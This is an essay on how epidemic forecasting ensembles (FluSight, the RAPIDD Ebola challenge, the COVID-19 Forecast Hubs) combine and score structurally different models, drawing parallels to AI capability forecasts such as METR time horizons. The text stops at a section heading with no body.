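# What epidemic forecasting ensembles teach about combining structurally different AI risk models

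## How differing models are combined and scored

A multi-model ensemble combines the outputs of several separately built models into one forecast. Meteorologists, economists, climate scientists and epidemiologists use them. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) credits J. M. Bates and Clive Granger with showing in 1969 that an average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either.

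Forecasts are harder to combine when the modelers hold different theories of the system. Suppose two models forecast how many beds a hospital ward will need next month. One predicts about 10 because it assumes that immunity lasts, and the other predicts about 30 because it assumes that immunity fades. The hospital could plan for the average, 20 beds, although neither model makes 20 likely. Or it could treat 10 and 30 as separate possibilities and consider the consequences of each.

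The choice matters even when the central estimates agree, because many decisions depend on the chance of crossing a threshold. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams modelled the same policies for the same outbreak. For a county with 200 hospital beds, two of the policies led to similar median peaks in hospital cases, but the chance of running out of beds was 34% under a two-week intervention and 11% if the county remained closed.

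### Parameter and structural uncertainty

Two forecasts may differ partly because modellers put different numbers into their equations. Doubt about those numbers is called parameter uncertainty, while structural uncertainty is doubt about the equations themselves and the mechanisms they represent.

D'Agostino McGowan, Grantz and Murray (2021), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models*, give an example small enough to work by hand. They estimate R₀, the number of people whom one infectious person would infect in a population with no immunity, from the growth of early case counts. The simplest epidemic model, known as SIR, moves people from susceptible to infectious to recovered. In that model

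R₀ = 1 + (growth rate × infectious period)

With a growth rate of 0.1 per day and an infectious period of 5 days, R₀ is 1.5. A slightly richer model, SEIR, adds a latent stage in which people carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on, and the formula gains a second factor:

R₀ = (1 + growth rate × infectious period) × (1 + growth rate × latent period)

If the latent stage also lasts 5 days, R₀ is 2.25, even though the case counts and the infectious period have not changed. The latent stage lengthens the time between generations of cases, so each person must infect more others to produce the same daily growth. In both models the epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, which is 33% under the first structure and 56% under the second.

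D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues then kept the SIR structure and varied its two inputs, drawing the growth rate from between 0.05 and 0.16 and the infectious period from between 4 and 6 days. The resulting 95% interval for R₀ ran from 1.2 to 1.9, which excludes the SEIR estimate of 2.25. Measuring the two inputs better would only have narrowed the interval around the SIR estimate.

Structure does not always matter more than inputs. A third version of the model, with more realistic variation in how long each stage lasts, gives 2.17, which is close to the SEIR figure. The same researchers also reworked a published estimate of R₀ for the COVID-19 virus, using a growth rate from another analysis of the Wuhan outbreak. This change of input lowered the estimate from 5.8 (interval 4.4 to 7.7) to 2.3 (interval 1.6 to 3.3). The new estimate falls outside the original interval because an interval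 covers only the uncertainties the modeller includes.

METR, a research non-profit, provides a close parallel in AI forecasting. It measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of leading systems had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days that expresses parameter uncertainty. Over two more years, the horizon would grow about 113-fold at the fast end of that interval and about 23-fold at the slow end, a fivefold difference.

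Both ends assume exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's data up to November 2025. Growth along such a curve speeds up until the midpoint and then slows, and the curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The fitted midpoint was June 6, 2025, which implies a ceiling of a few hours. The sigmoid fitted the available data more closely than the exponential, but they fitted the two curves by different criteria and had no later data to test them on. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they did not offer the sigmoid as a forecast.

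Newer systems soon passed that ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with just under three hours for the last system in Ge and colleagues' data. This is strong evidence against their particular curve, but much weaker evidence against sigmoids in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a ceiling just above that range would be hard to detect.

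### The linear pool, the quantile average and the median

Combining probabilistic forecasts requires two ways of describing a distribution. The cumulative probability F(x) is the chance that the outcome will be x or less. The quantile Q(θ) is the inverse of F, the value that the outcome will be at or below with probability θ, so Q(0.5) is the median and Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile. Let model i have cumulative probability Fᵢ, quantiles Qᵢ and weight wᵢ, where the weights sum to 1.

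The linear pool averages the probabilities at each value:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone and call it the prevalent method. The result is the distribution one would get by picking a model at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drawing an outcome from that model. Its mean is the weighted average of the models' means. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

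variance of the pool = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

The second term carries the disagreement between models into the final forecast.

The quantile average, also known as the Vincent average, averages the values at each probability level:

Q(θ) = w₁Q₁(θ) + w₂Q₂(θ) + … + wₙQₙ(θ)

It has the same mean as the linear pool, and its variance is never larger. The median ensemble replaces the average with the middle value:

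Q(θ) = the median of Q₁(θ), Q₂(θ), …, Qₙ(θ)

The hospital ward example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose model A's forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 beds and a standard deviation of 2, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 8 and 12. Model B's forecast has the same shape and standard deviation but a mean of 30. With equal weights, the linear pool has a mean of 20. Its variance is 104, of which 4 comes from the models' own spread and 100 from the gap between their means, so its standard deviation is about 10.2. The pooled distribution has two peaks, at 10 and 30, with almost no probability around 20.

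The quantile average of the same two forecasts is a single bell curve with a mean of 20 beds and a standard deviation of 2. It gives a 95% chance that the ward will need between 16 and 24 beds, while models A and B each give that range about one chance in 740. The chance that the ward will need fewer than 12 beds is about 42% under the linear pool and about 0.003% under the quantile average. A hospital that prepared 25 beds would run short half the time under the linear pool and less than 1% of the time under the quantile average.

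With only two models, the median at each quantile is the same as the average, so a third model is needed to show how a median ensemble differs. Model C has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. At every quantile, C's value lies between those of A and B, so the median ensemble is identical to C. It puts the chance of needing more than 25 beds at practically zero, while the linear pool of the three models still puts it at 33%. Howerton and colleagues describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which means dropping outlying values before averaging. Trimming protects a forecast against one team's mistake, but it also removes the one team that was right when the others shared an error.

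No formula can determine which of these results a forecaster should use. Howerton and colleagues base the choice on whether the models describe competing possibilities or are noisy estimates of the same one. The forecaster must also choose how to weight the models. Weights can be equal or based on each model's past performance, but either scheme can count one idea several times if the models have a common origin.

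### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For an event that either happens or does not, the most familiar is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p should expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the expected score.

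The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a chance of 1% and another gave it 0.01%, and the event happened. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would score minus infinity. Organisers sometimes cap the penalty to avoid infinite scores, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that this makes the score improper.

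### Scoring a range

Epidemic forecasts are mostly about quantities such as weekly deaths, and teams often submit a set of intervals instead of a full distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared project to which many teams sent forecasts of the same targets in the same format, asked for a median and eleven intervals. The interval score grades one of them. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of an interval, let α be the probability that the forecaster leaves outside it (0.1 for a 90% interval), and let y be the outcome. Then

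interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The score penalizes wide intervals and also penalizes misses by the distance from the outcome y to the interval, which is zero if y lies inside. The penalty for a miss is larger when the forecaster claimed more certainty that the interval would contain the outcome, so each unit outside a 90% interval adds 20 points, while each unit outside a 50% interval adds 4.

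The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over the K intervals of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

A lower WIS is again better. The score is proper and has the same units as the forecast, such as beds or deaths. For a single-number forecast, it equals the size of the error.

The quantile average for the hospital ward is reported as a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval. If the ward turns out to need 10 beds, the median of 20 misses by 10, and half of that is 5. The 50% interval runs from 18.65 to 21.35. Its score is the width of 2.7 plus 4 times the miss of 8.65, or 37.3, and a quarter of that is 9.3. The 90% interval runs from 16.71 to 23.29. Its score is the width of 6.58 plus 20 times the miss of 6.71, or 140.8, and one twentieth of that is 7.0. The three parts add up to 21.4, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 8.5.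 The same steps produce the other entries below.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 10 beds are needed | WIS if 20 beds are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8.7 to 11.3 | 6.7 to 13.3 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Model B | 30 | 28.7 to 31.3 | 26.7 to 33.3 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Linear pool | 20 | 10 to 30 | 7.4 to 32.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Quantile average | 20 | 18.7 to 21.3 | 16.7 to 23.3 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

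The linear pool scores much better than the quantile average if one of the two models is right, but much worse if the truth lies halfway between them. In both cases the pool scores better than the average of the two models' scores, which is 9.5 in the first case and 8.5 in the second. It does not beat model A when model A is right, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be right.

The WIS and the logarithmic score can rank forecasts differently because the WIS takes account of how far a forecast is from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190 cases, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The second gets the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are generally closer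 to 190.

### Calibration, sharpness and baselines

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given a 20% chance, for example, should happen about 20% of the time. For intervals, the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident. This check needs many outcomes. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, and a forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still capture ten outcomes out of ten about a third of the time.

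A forecast can be well calibrated but of little use. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated over the years but won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, which is how narrow the forecast is regardless of the outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan state the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The interval score combines both in one number, using the interval's width to measure sharpness and adding penalties for poor calibration.

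Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a large family of proper scores, including the Brier score, the linear pool's score equals the average score of its members minus a measure of how much they disagree. For example, if two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, their equally weighted pool gives it 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.53 and the pool scores 0.49. If it does not, the figures are 0.13 and 0.09. The pool's score is 0.04 lower, and so better, in both cases. For members of a given average quality, more disagreement therefore makes a better pool. Krüger also shows that equal weights are the best choice under these scores if all members have the same expected score and every pair has the same expected disagreement.

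But disagreement between the models also widens the pooled forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that a linear pool of calibrated models is underconfident, because it adds the spread between the models to individual spreads that were already wide enough. Krüger finds that quantile averaging is also underconfident in that situation, though less so. In practice the individual forecasts are often too narrow, and then the extra width helps. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a single team's projections tended to capture less than half of the spread in the combined result.

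A WIS of 4.5 beds could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the ward's needs are to predict. Evaluators therefore also score a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast such as "the same as last month", and divide the pool's WIS by the baseline's. If the baseline's WIS were 6.0, the ratio would be 0.75. A ratio below 1 indicates skill relative to the baseline. Bracher and colleagues note that forecasts made far ahead tend to have more variable scores, which can dominate an average, so they recommend looking at each distance ahead separately.

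Researchers have already used such scores to choose between structures in AI measurement. METR tried several curves relating the length of a task to an AI system's chance of completing it, and the choice of curve changed the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and scored each curve's predictions for the missing tasks. The best curve had the same steepness for all systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used that curve as its baseline and improved on it under a set of proper scores. Its curves let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans, and in its fit difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,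 although both are tenfold increases.

They could make this comparison because they had results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, which gave them plenty of outcomes to hold back. Their fit doesn't use release dates, so the scores can't show whether the horizon will keep growing exponentially or flatten out, which is where METR's trend and the curve of Ge and colleagues differ. Forecasts of that growth can only be scored against later measurements.

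### The AI estimates

The problem of combining models arises with three kinds of AI estimate. Timeline models estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the computing effort required in three ways and combines the results in a weighted mixture. Expert panels ask specialists and experienced forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, but panelists may not state the reasoning behind their numbers. Causal models of misuse calculate risk from separate estimates for each part of an attack, such as how many people attempt it, how likely they are to succeed with and without AI help, and how much harm follows.

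## Influenza and Ebola forecasting challenges

In the early 2010s many groups forecast influenza in the United States, but they forecast different quantities, judged accuracy by different measures, and mostly published their results months or years later. This made their forecasts hard to compare, as Rebecca Borchering of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described at the workshop covered in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. CDC launched a forecasting challenge, now known as FluSight, for the 2013–14 season and has run it every season since except 2020–21.

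FluSight eventually had every team forecast the same targets in the same format. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan et al., 2019) describes the rules for 2017–18. Each week from early November to mid-May, teams forecast seven targets for the whole country and for each of ten regions. Four targets were the percentage of outpatient visits for flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks beyond the latest published figure. The other three were the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the height of the peak. Teams assigned probabilities to fixed bins, which were one week wide for timing and 0.1 percentage points wide for percentages. Because all teams used the same targets and bins, CDC could average their forecasts, and from 2015–16 its unweighted average was among the best performers each season.

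### A score that rewarded misreporting

CDC's early scoring rule was a variant of the logarithmic score. The ordinary version gives no credit for near misses, so a forecast that misses by a tenth of a percentage point can score as badly as one that misses by five points. CDC wanted to measure accuracy that mattered in practice, so its "multibin" score also counted the probability in nearby bins:

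multibin score = log(probability given to the outcome's bin and its neighbours)

The neighbours were one week on either side for timing questions and five bins on either side for illness levels. The best possible score was 0.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows with small examples why this rule is improper. Suppose a team believes the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. It can report that belief or claim to be certain of week 4.

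| Actual peak | Multibin score, honest report | Multibin score, "certainly week 4" | Ordinary log score, honest report | Ordinary log score, "certainly week 4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | minus infinity |
| Week 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Week 5 | −0.41 | 0 | −1.10 | minus infinity |

Under the multibin score, the false claim does at least as well as the honest report whatever happens, because week 4 is next to both of the other weeks. The honest team's expected score is −0.27, and the dishonest team's is 0. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, the same false claim would score negative infinity two times out of three.

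Misreporting can also shift a forecast away from the week the team considers most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team believes week 2 has a 60% chance of being the peak and spreads the remaining 40% over weeks 3 to 6. Its best strategy is to report about 91% for week 3, 9% for week 5 and nothing for week 2. Someone using that forecast to plan hospital staffing would think the team had ruled out week 2.

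To test whether this mattered in practice, Bracher rewrote the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17 to exploit the rule. The average score improved for all seven targets, by 0.03 to 0.11. Some of the rewritten forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health department. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But forecasters often tune their models automatically to do well on the official measure, which could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

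CDC used the multibin score until the 2018–19 season, according to Bracher and colleagues. It then switched to the ordinary logarithmic score, with a floor of −10. For 2021–22, CDC changed the main target to weekly hospital admissions for confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* scores those forecasts with the WIS, a proper score that gives credit for near misses, as CDC had wanted.

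### The FluSight Network and trained weights

In early 2017 four research teams formed the FluSight Network to test whether weighting models by past accuracy could produce better forecasts than CDC's plain average. They pooled 21 models, seven of which described how infection spreads through a population, like the SIR model. Most of the others fitted statistical patterns to past seasons. Each team produced forecasts for the 2010–11 to 2016–17 seasons, using as far as possible only data available at the time of each forecast.

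The Network combined the models in a linear pool and compared five ways of setting the weights:

| Weighting scheme | Number of weights | Average score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | none to estimate | lower than the best trained scheme |
| One weight per model | 21 | 0.400 |
| Separate weights for weekly and seasonal targets | 42 | 0.406 |
| Separate weights for each of the seven targets | 147 | 0.404 |
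| Separate weights for each target and region | 1,617 | 0.400 |

The score is the multibin score converted back to a probability, so 0.406 means that the ensemble assigned a geometric average probability of 41% to the range CDC counted as accurate. Reich and colleagues scored each season using weights fitted to the other six. The most complex weighting scheme did no better than one weight per model. With only seven seasons of data, additional weights can easily fit chance patterns in past seasons.

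The Network had committed in advance to entering whichever scheme did best in training, so in 2017–18 it submitted real-time forecasts from the one with 42 weights. That season was a hard test because the national peak matched the two highest since 1997, and in some regions the peak was more than 20% above any earlier one. The ensemble's score fell to 0.337, but it still beat all 21 of its members and came second among the 29 entries to the challenge, behind an ensemble of human judgments.

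CDC's unweighted average scored 0.321, so the trained ensemble gave the accurate range about 1.6 percentage points more probability, a relative gain of 5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because CDC averaged 28 models, more than two thirds of which were not in the Network's pool. The trained ensemble also beat an equally weighted average of its own 21 models, which is a fairer test of weighting.

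The size of the ensemble's gain is somewhat uncertain because of the scoring rule. The gain is about 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, similar to what Bracher obtained by rewriting the Los Alamos forecasts. The Network fitted the ensemble's weights to the multibin score, whereas the teams had tuned most of the component models to the ordinary logarithmic score. Part of the ensemble's advantage may therefore come from a better fit to an improper rule. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the ensemble also ranked second among the selected models on the size of its errors.

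A single model's past accuracy was a poor guide to how it would perform later. Ten of the 21 models beat the best long-run performer in at least one season. The ensemble succeeded by avoiding bad results. Reich and colleagues compared six leading models on 77 combinations of target and region, and the ensemble was the only one that never came last.

The most accurate single model in training received no weight, because it was a mixture of other models from the same team that were already in the pool. Equal weights would have counted those models twice. The Network avoided this by choosing all the weights together to make the ensemble accurate. Weighting each model by its own accuracy would have given the mixture a high weight.

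### Recent influenza seasons

CDC adopted the Network's ensemble for 2018–19, but its current ensemble takes the unweighted median of the submitted forecasts at each quantile. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained weights would have improved the current ensemble. The set of submitted models changed from year to year, so they couldn't train on earlier seasons as the Network had. Instead, they based the weights on each model's performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows the current ensemble and one alternative, a median weighted by performance over the last two weeks. Ratios below 1 favour the forecast named first.

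| Season | Current ensemble's WIS ÷ baseline's, states | Current ensemble's 95% coverage, states | Two-week weights ÷ current ensemble, states | Two-week weights ÷ current ensemble, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.73 | 81% | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 92% | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 2024–25 | 0.60 | 91% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Weighting models by recent performance improved the state forecasts in all three seasons but made the national forecast worse in two of them. A weighted mean was riskier. With two-week weights, its national WIS was 2.3 times that of the current ensemble in 2022–23, worse than the baseline, but 0.80 times that of the current ensemble in 2024–25, the best of any national method. Each year a trained scheme performed best, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it would be, and Frutos and colleagues suggest that the unweighted median may be preferable until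 one scheme wins more consistently.

The most recent of these seasons was unusual. It had two peaks and reached more than 50,000 admissions a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons (Redman and Mullany, 2026, *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*). CDC's ensemble still had a WIS 40% below that of the baseline, which forecasts no change from the latest week. Its 95% intervals for the states were slightly too narrow, containing 91% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals were too wide, containing 61%.

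The ensemble was close to the top that season but not first. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists a model whose average WIS was about 9% lower than the ensemble's, and Delphi's own entry was ahead by less than 1%. CDC's ensemble had ranked second in 2021–22, fifth in 2022–23 and second again in 2023–24. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found it among the top performers in all ten seasons they studied. No type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones when the target was doctor visits, but not consistently after the target changed to hospital admissions.

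Individual models often failed to beat the baseline. Only 6 of 23 beat it in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 in 2022–23. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, 19 of 28 did. The ensemble forecast sudden changes poorly, and its 50% intervals missed the rise of November 2023 and the fall of January 2024, when a forecast of "no change" is least useful and hospitals most need a better one. Skill and coverage also declined as forecasts extended further ahead, even though the maximum was only four weeks.

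### Synthetic Ebola outbreaks

Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters can build up a record. Ebola forecasters had none when the disease spread through West Africa in 2014. That September, CDC projected 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nobody acted to control the epidemic. After a large international response, the region recorded about 28,000 cases in all. The gap doesn't show that the projection was wrong, because the projection was for an uncontrolled epidemic. Forecasts were also difficult to compare afterwards, because research groups had made them at different times, from different data and for different areas.

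In late 2015, the US research programme RAPIDD therefore held a forecasting contest on invented outbreaks. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers simulated four epidemics with a detailed model of Liberia's households, hospitals and burials, then degraded the data to imitate the incomplete reports of a real emergency. At five points in each outbreak, eight teams received these data and forecast new cases one to four weeks ahead, the size and timing of the peak, and the final number of cases.

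The table gives the average percentage error of the weekly case forecasts. The organisers added the weighted average after the contest, and it gave more weight to models that had been accurate earlier in the outbreak. The baseline extrapolated from recent case counts.

| Outbreak and data | Median team | Best team | Plain mean of teams | Weighted average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: controlled, rich data | 24% | 10% | 13% | 9% | 31% |
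| 2: controlled, intermediate data | 48% | 27% | 39% | 40% | 37% |
| 3: controlled, poor data | 63% | 36% | 51% | 46% | 124% |
| 4: uncontrolled, poor data | 24% | 15% | 16% | 13% | 35% |
| All four | 40% | 30% | 30% | 27% | 57% |

Across the four outbreaks, the weighted average ranked first and the plain mean matched the best team. However, the best team beat both ensembles in outbreaks 2 and 3, and the baseline also beat them in outbreak 2. Weighting reduced the overall error by only three percentage points, whereas the plain mean's error was ten points lower than the median team's.

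Errors more than doubled from the first outbreak to the third as the data got worse. The low percentage errors in outbreak 4 are misleading, because the teams misjudged its direction. Random noise made cases appear to fall near the fourth forecasting point, and most models treated this as a real decline in transmission, but cases then rose again. The median error in peak timing was eight weeks in this outbreak and zero in the other three. Averaging could not correct the mistake, because the teams had all received the same misleading data.

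At the first forecasting point, estimates of an outbreak's final size were off by 260% to 800%. By the second, just before the peak, the errors had fallen to between 10% and 20%. Policy makers had told the organisers that an early estimate of final size was among the most useful things a model could provide.

The teams were also overconfident. On average, their 50% intervals for weekly cases contained the true value only 39% of the time. More detailed models were not more accurate. Two of the three most accurate models had only two parameters, but so did the least accurate one.

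### Uses and limits of manufactured truth

The organisers had simulated the outbreaks, so they could check the teams' estimates of quantities that nobody observes directly. At the start of each simulated epidemic, each case infected 1.5 to 1.6 others on average. The teams' first estimates of this number ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, partly because they had not agreed on a common method.

The organisers could also test how well a forecaster would do with the correct model structure, which is impossible for a real epidemic because nobody has the true model. A separate group fitted the model that had generated the outbreaks to the degraded data, without knowing the original settings. The group's weekly forecasts still had an average error of 24%, compared with 27% for the weighted average of the eight teams. Most of the ensemble's error would therefore have remained even if every team had known the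 right equations. The comparison is approximate, since this group knew the model's geography but did not use the written situation reports that the teams received.

The four outbreaks differed in both their course and their data quality, so the contest can't show exactly how much the bad data hurt the forecasts. Viboud and colleagues suggest that future contests give forecasters the same outbreak with and without the added noise. Each outbreak was also a single random run of the simulation, and the teams could have ranked differently on another run with the same settings.

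A simulation cannot show whether its assumptions hold in the real world. Viboud and colleagues chose a generating model that had reproduced the actual spread of Ebola in Liberia and Guinea, which is some reason to trust it. But the forecasting teams knew the data came from this published model, and they had a practice set in advance. No simulated outbreak could contain a mechanism the model's designers had left out. Climate scientists face the same limit when they treat one model's output as the truth and test other models against it.

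An invented history of AI progress could similarly be used to test how well forecasters recover a trend from noisy benchmark results. Its designers would first have to decide whether progress continues exponentially or levels off, so the exercise would provide no evidence about which to expect.

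## The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs

When COVID-19 arrived, American forecasters already had shared targets and a common format from FluSight, but they had no past seasons of the new disease to learn from. In April 2020, CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. More than 90 teams from universities, companies and government contributed, along with some individuals. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hub held over 92 million predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths by May 2022.

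### A week at the US hub

In the round that closed on Monday, October 12, 2020, each team uploaded a file of forecasts for the coming weeks. A forecast of one state's deaths in one week consisted of 23 quantiles. Case forecasts needed only seven quantiles, because teams could also forecast cases in more than 3,000 counties. The "one week ahead" target was the number of deaths reported from Sunday, October 11 to Saturday, October 17.

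Software then checked each file and rejected any that had the wrong quantile levels or inconsistent dates, or that were created more than two days before submission. It accepted any forecast in the right format, however implausible. The hub combined the eligible forecasts by taking the median at each quantile, and CDC published the result on its website. After October 17, anyone could score the forecasts against the counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University.

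The hub time-stamped every submission and kept the old versions, so no team could improve a forecast unnoticed after seeing the outcome. It also kept old versions of the case and death counts, which health departments often revised. To test a new method fairly on past weeks, researchers need the counts that forecasters had at the time.

### Forecasts of deaths

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models included the hub's ensemble and its "no change" baseline. The table shows both, along with some of the teams' models. The WIS is relative to the baseline's and adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts each team submitted.

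| Model | Relative WIS | 95% coverage | 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% | 22% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

The ensemble scored best, but only about 3% better than the best single model. Its main advantage was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. Yet it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Of the 26 models teams submitted, 17 beat the baseline, and most had intervals that were too narrow.

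A health department could not have reliably picked the best model in advance. Different models were the most accurate in different phases of the pandemic, and every model was the most accurate for at least one combination of place and week. Some of the leading models described how infection spreads, while others mostly fit statistical patterns.

Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts looked further ahead, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average WIS at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week, mostly because they underestimated the chance that deaths would rise. Over the first four weeks, the accuracy of the baseline, which predicts no change, fell even faster than the models' did, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week.

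A European hub adopted the same format and collected forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt et al., 2023) evaluated the hub's first year, from March 2021 to March 2022. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Using the median instead of the mean improved the ensemble more than any choice of weights did.

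### Why equal weights were hard to beat

Giving more weight to better models can often improve a combined forecast only slightly. Suppose two unbiased models make independent errors, with a standard deviation of 10 deaths for model A and 12 for model B. Equal weights give a combined error of 7.8. The best possible weights, 59% on A and 41% on B, reduce it only to 7.7. If B looks much better after a run of luck and the forecaster puts 80% of the weight on it, the error rises to 9.8. A forecaster who has to estimate the weights from a short record can therefore lose far more accuracy than the best weights would add.

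The hub's organisers tested this on real forecasts. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, chose the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and set their weights by the formula

weight of a model ∝ exp(−θ × its relative WIS)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and θ controls how strongly the weights favour good models. If θ is 0, all ten models get the same weight. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of a model that only equals the baseline. Each week the organisers chose the θ that would have worked best over those 12 weeks.

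The method beat equal weights for both cases and deaths on the forecasts used to develop it, which were made until April 2021. With its settings then fixed, it still beat equal weights for deaths on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022, but it did worse for cases.

One of the two difficulties Ray and colleagues point to was anomalies in the reported data. In February 2021 Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths all at once. Some models treated the spike as a real surge, and their forecasts for the state differed from other teams' by orders of magnitude. A week later the revised data spread those deaths over earlier dates. The hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020 to limit the effect of such outliers. Anomalies also distort the record a forecaster uses to estimate weights, since a model can look good against the first reported count and poor against the corrected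 one.

The other difficulty was that the models' relative skill kept changing. In July 2021 Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. The trained ensemble then gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and within weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which predicted the rise of the Omicron wave and then overshot near its peak. Ray and colleagues also calculated, with hindsight, the best weights for each week and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's best weights.

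### When training pays

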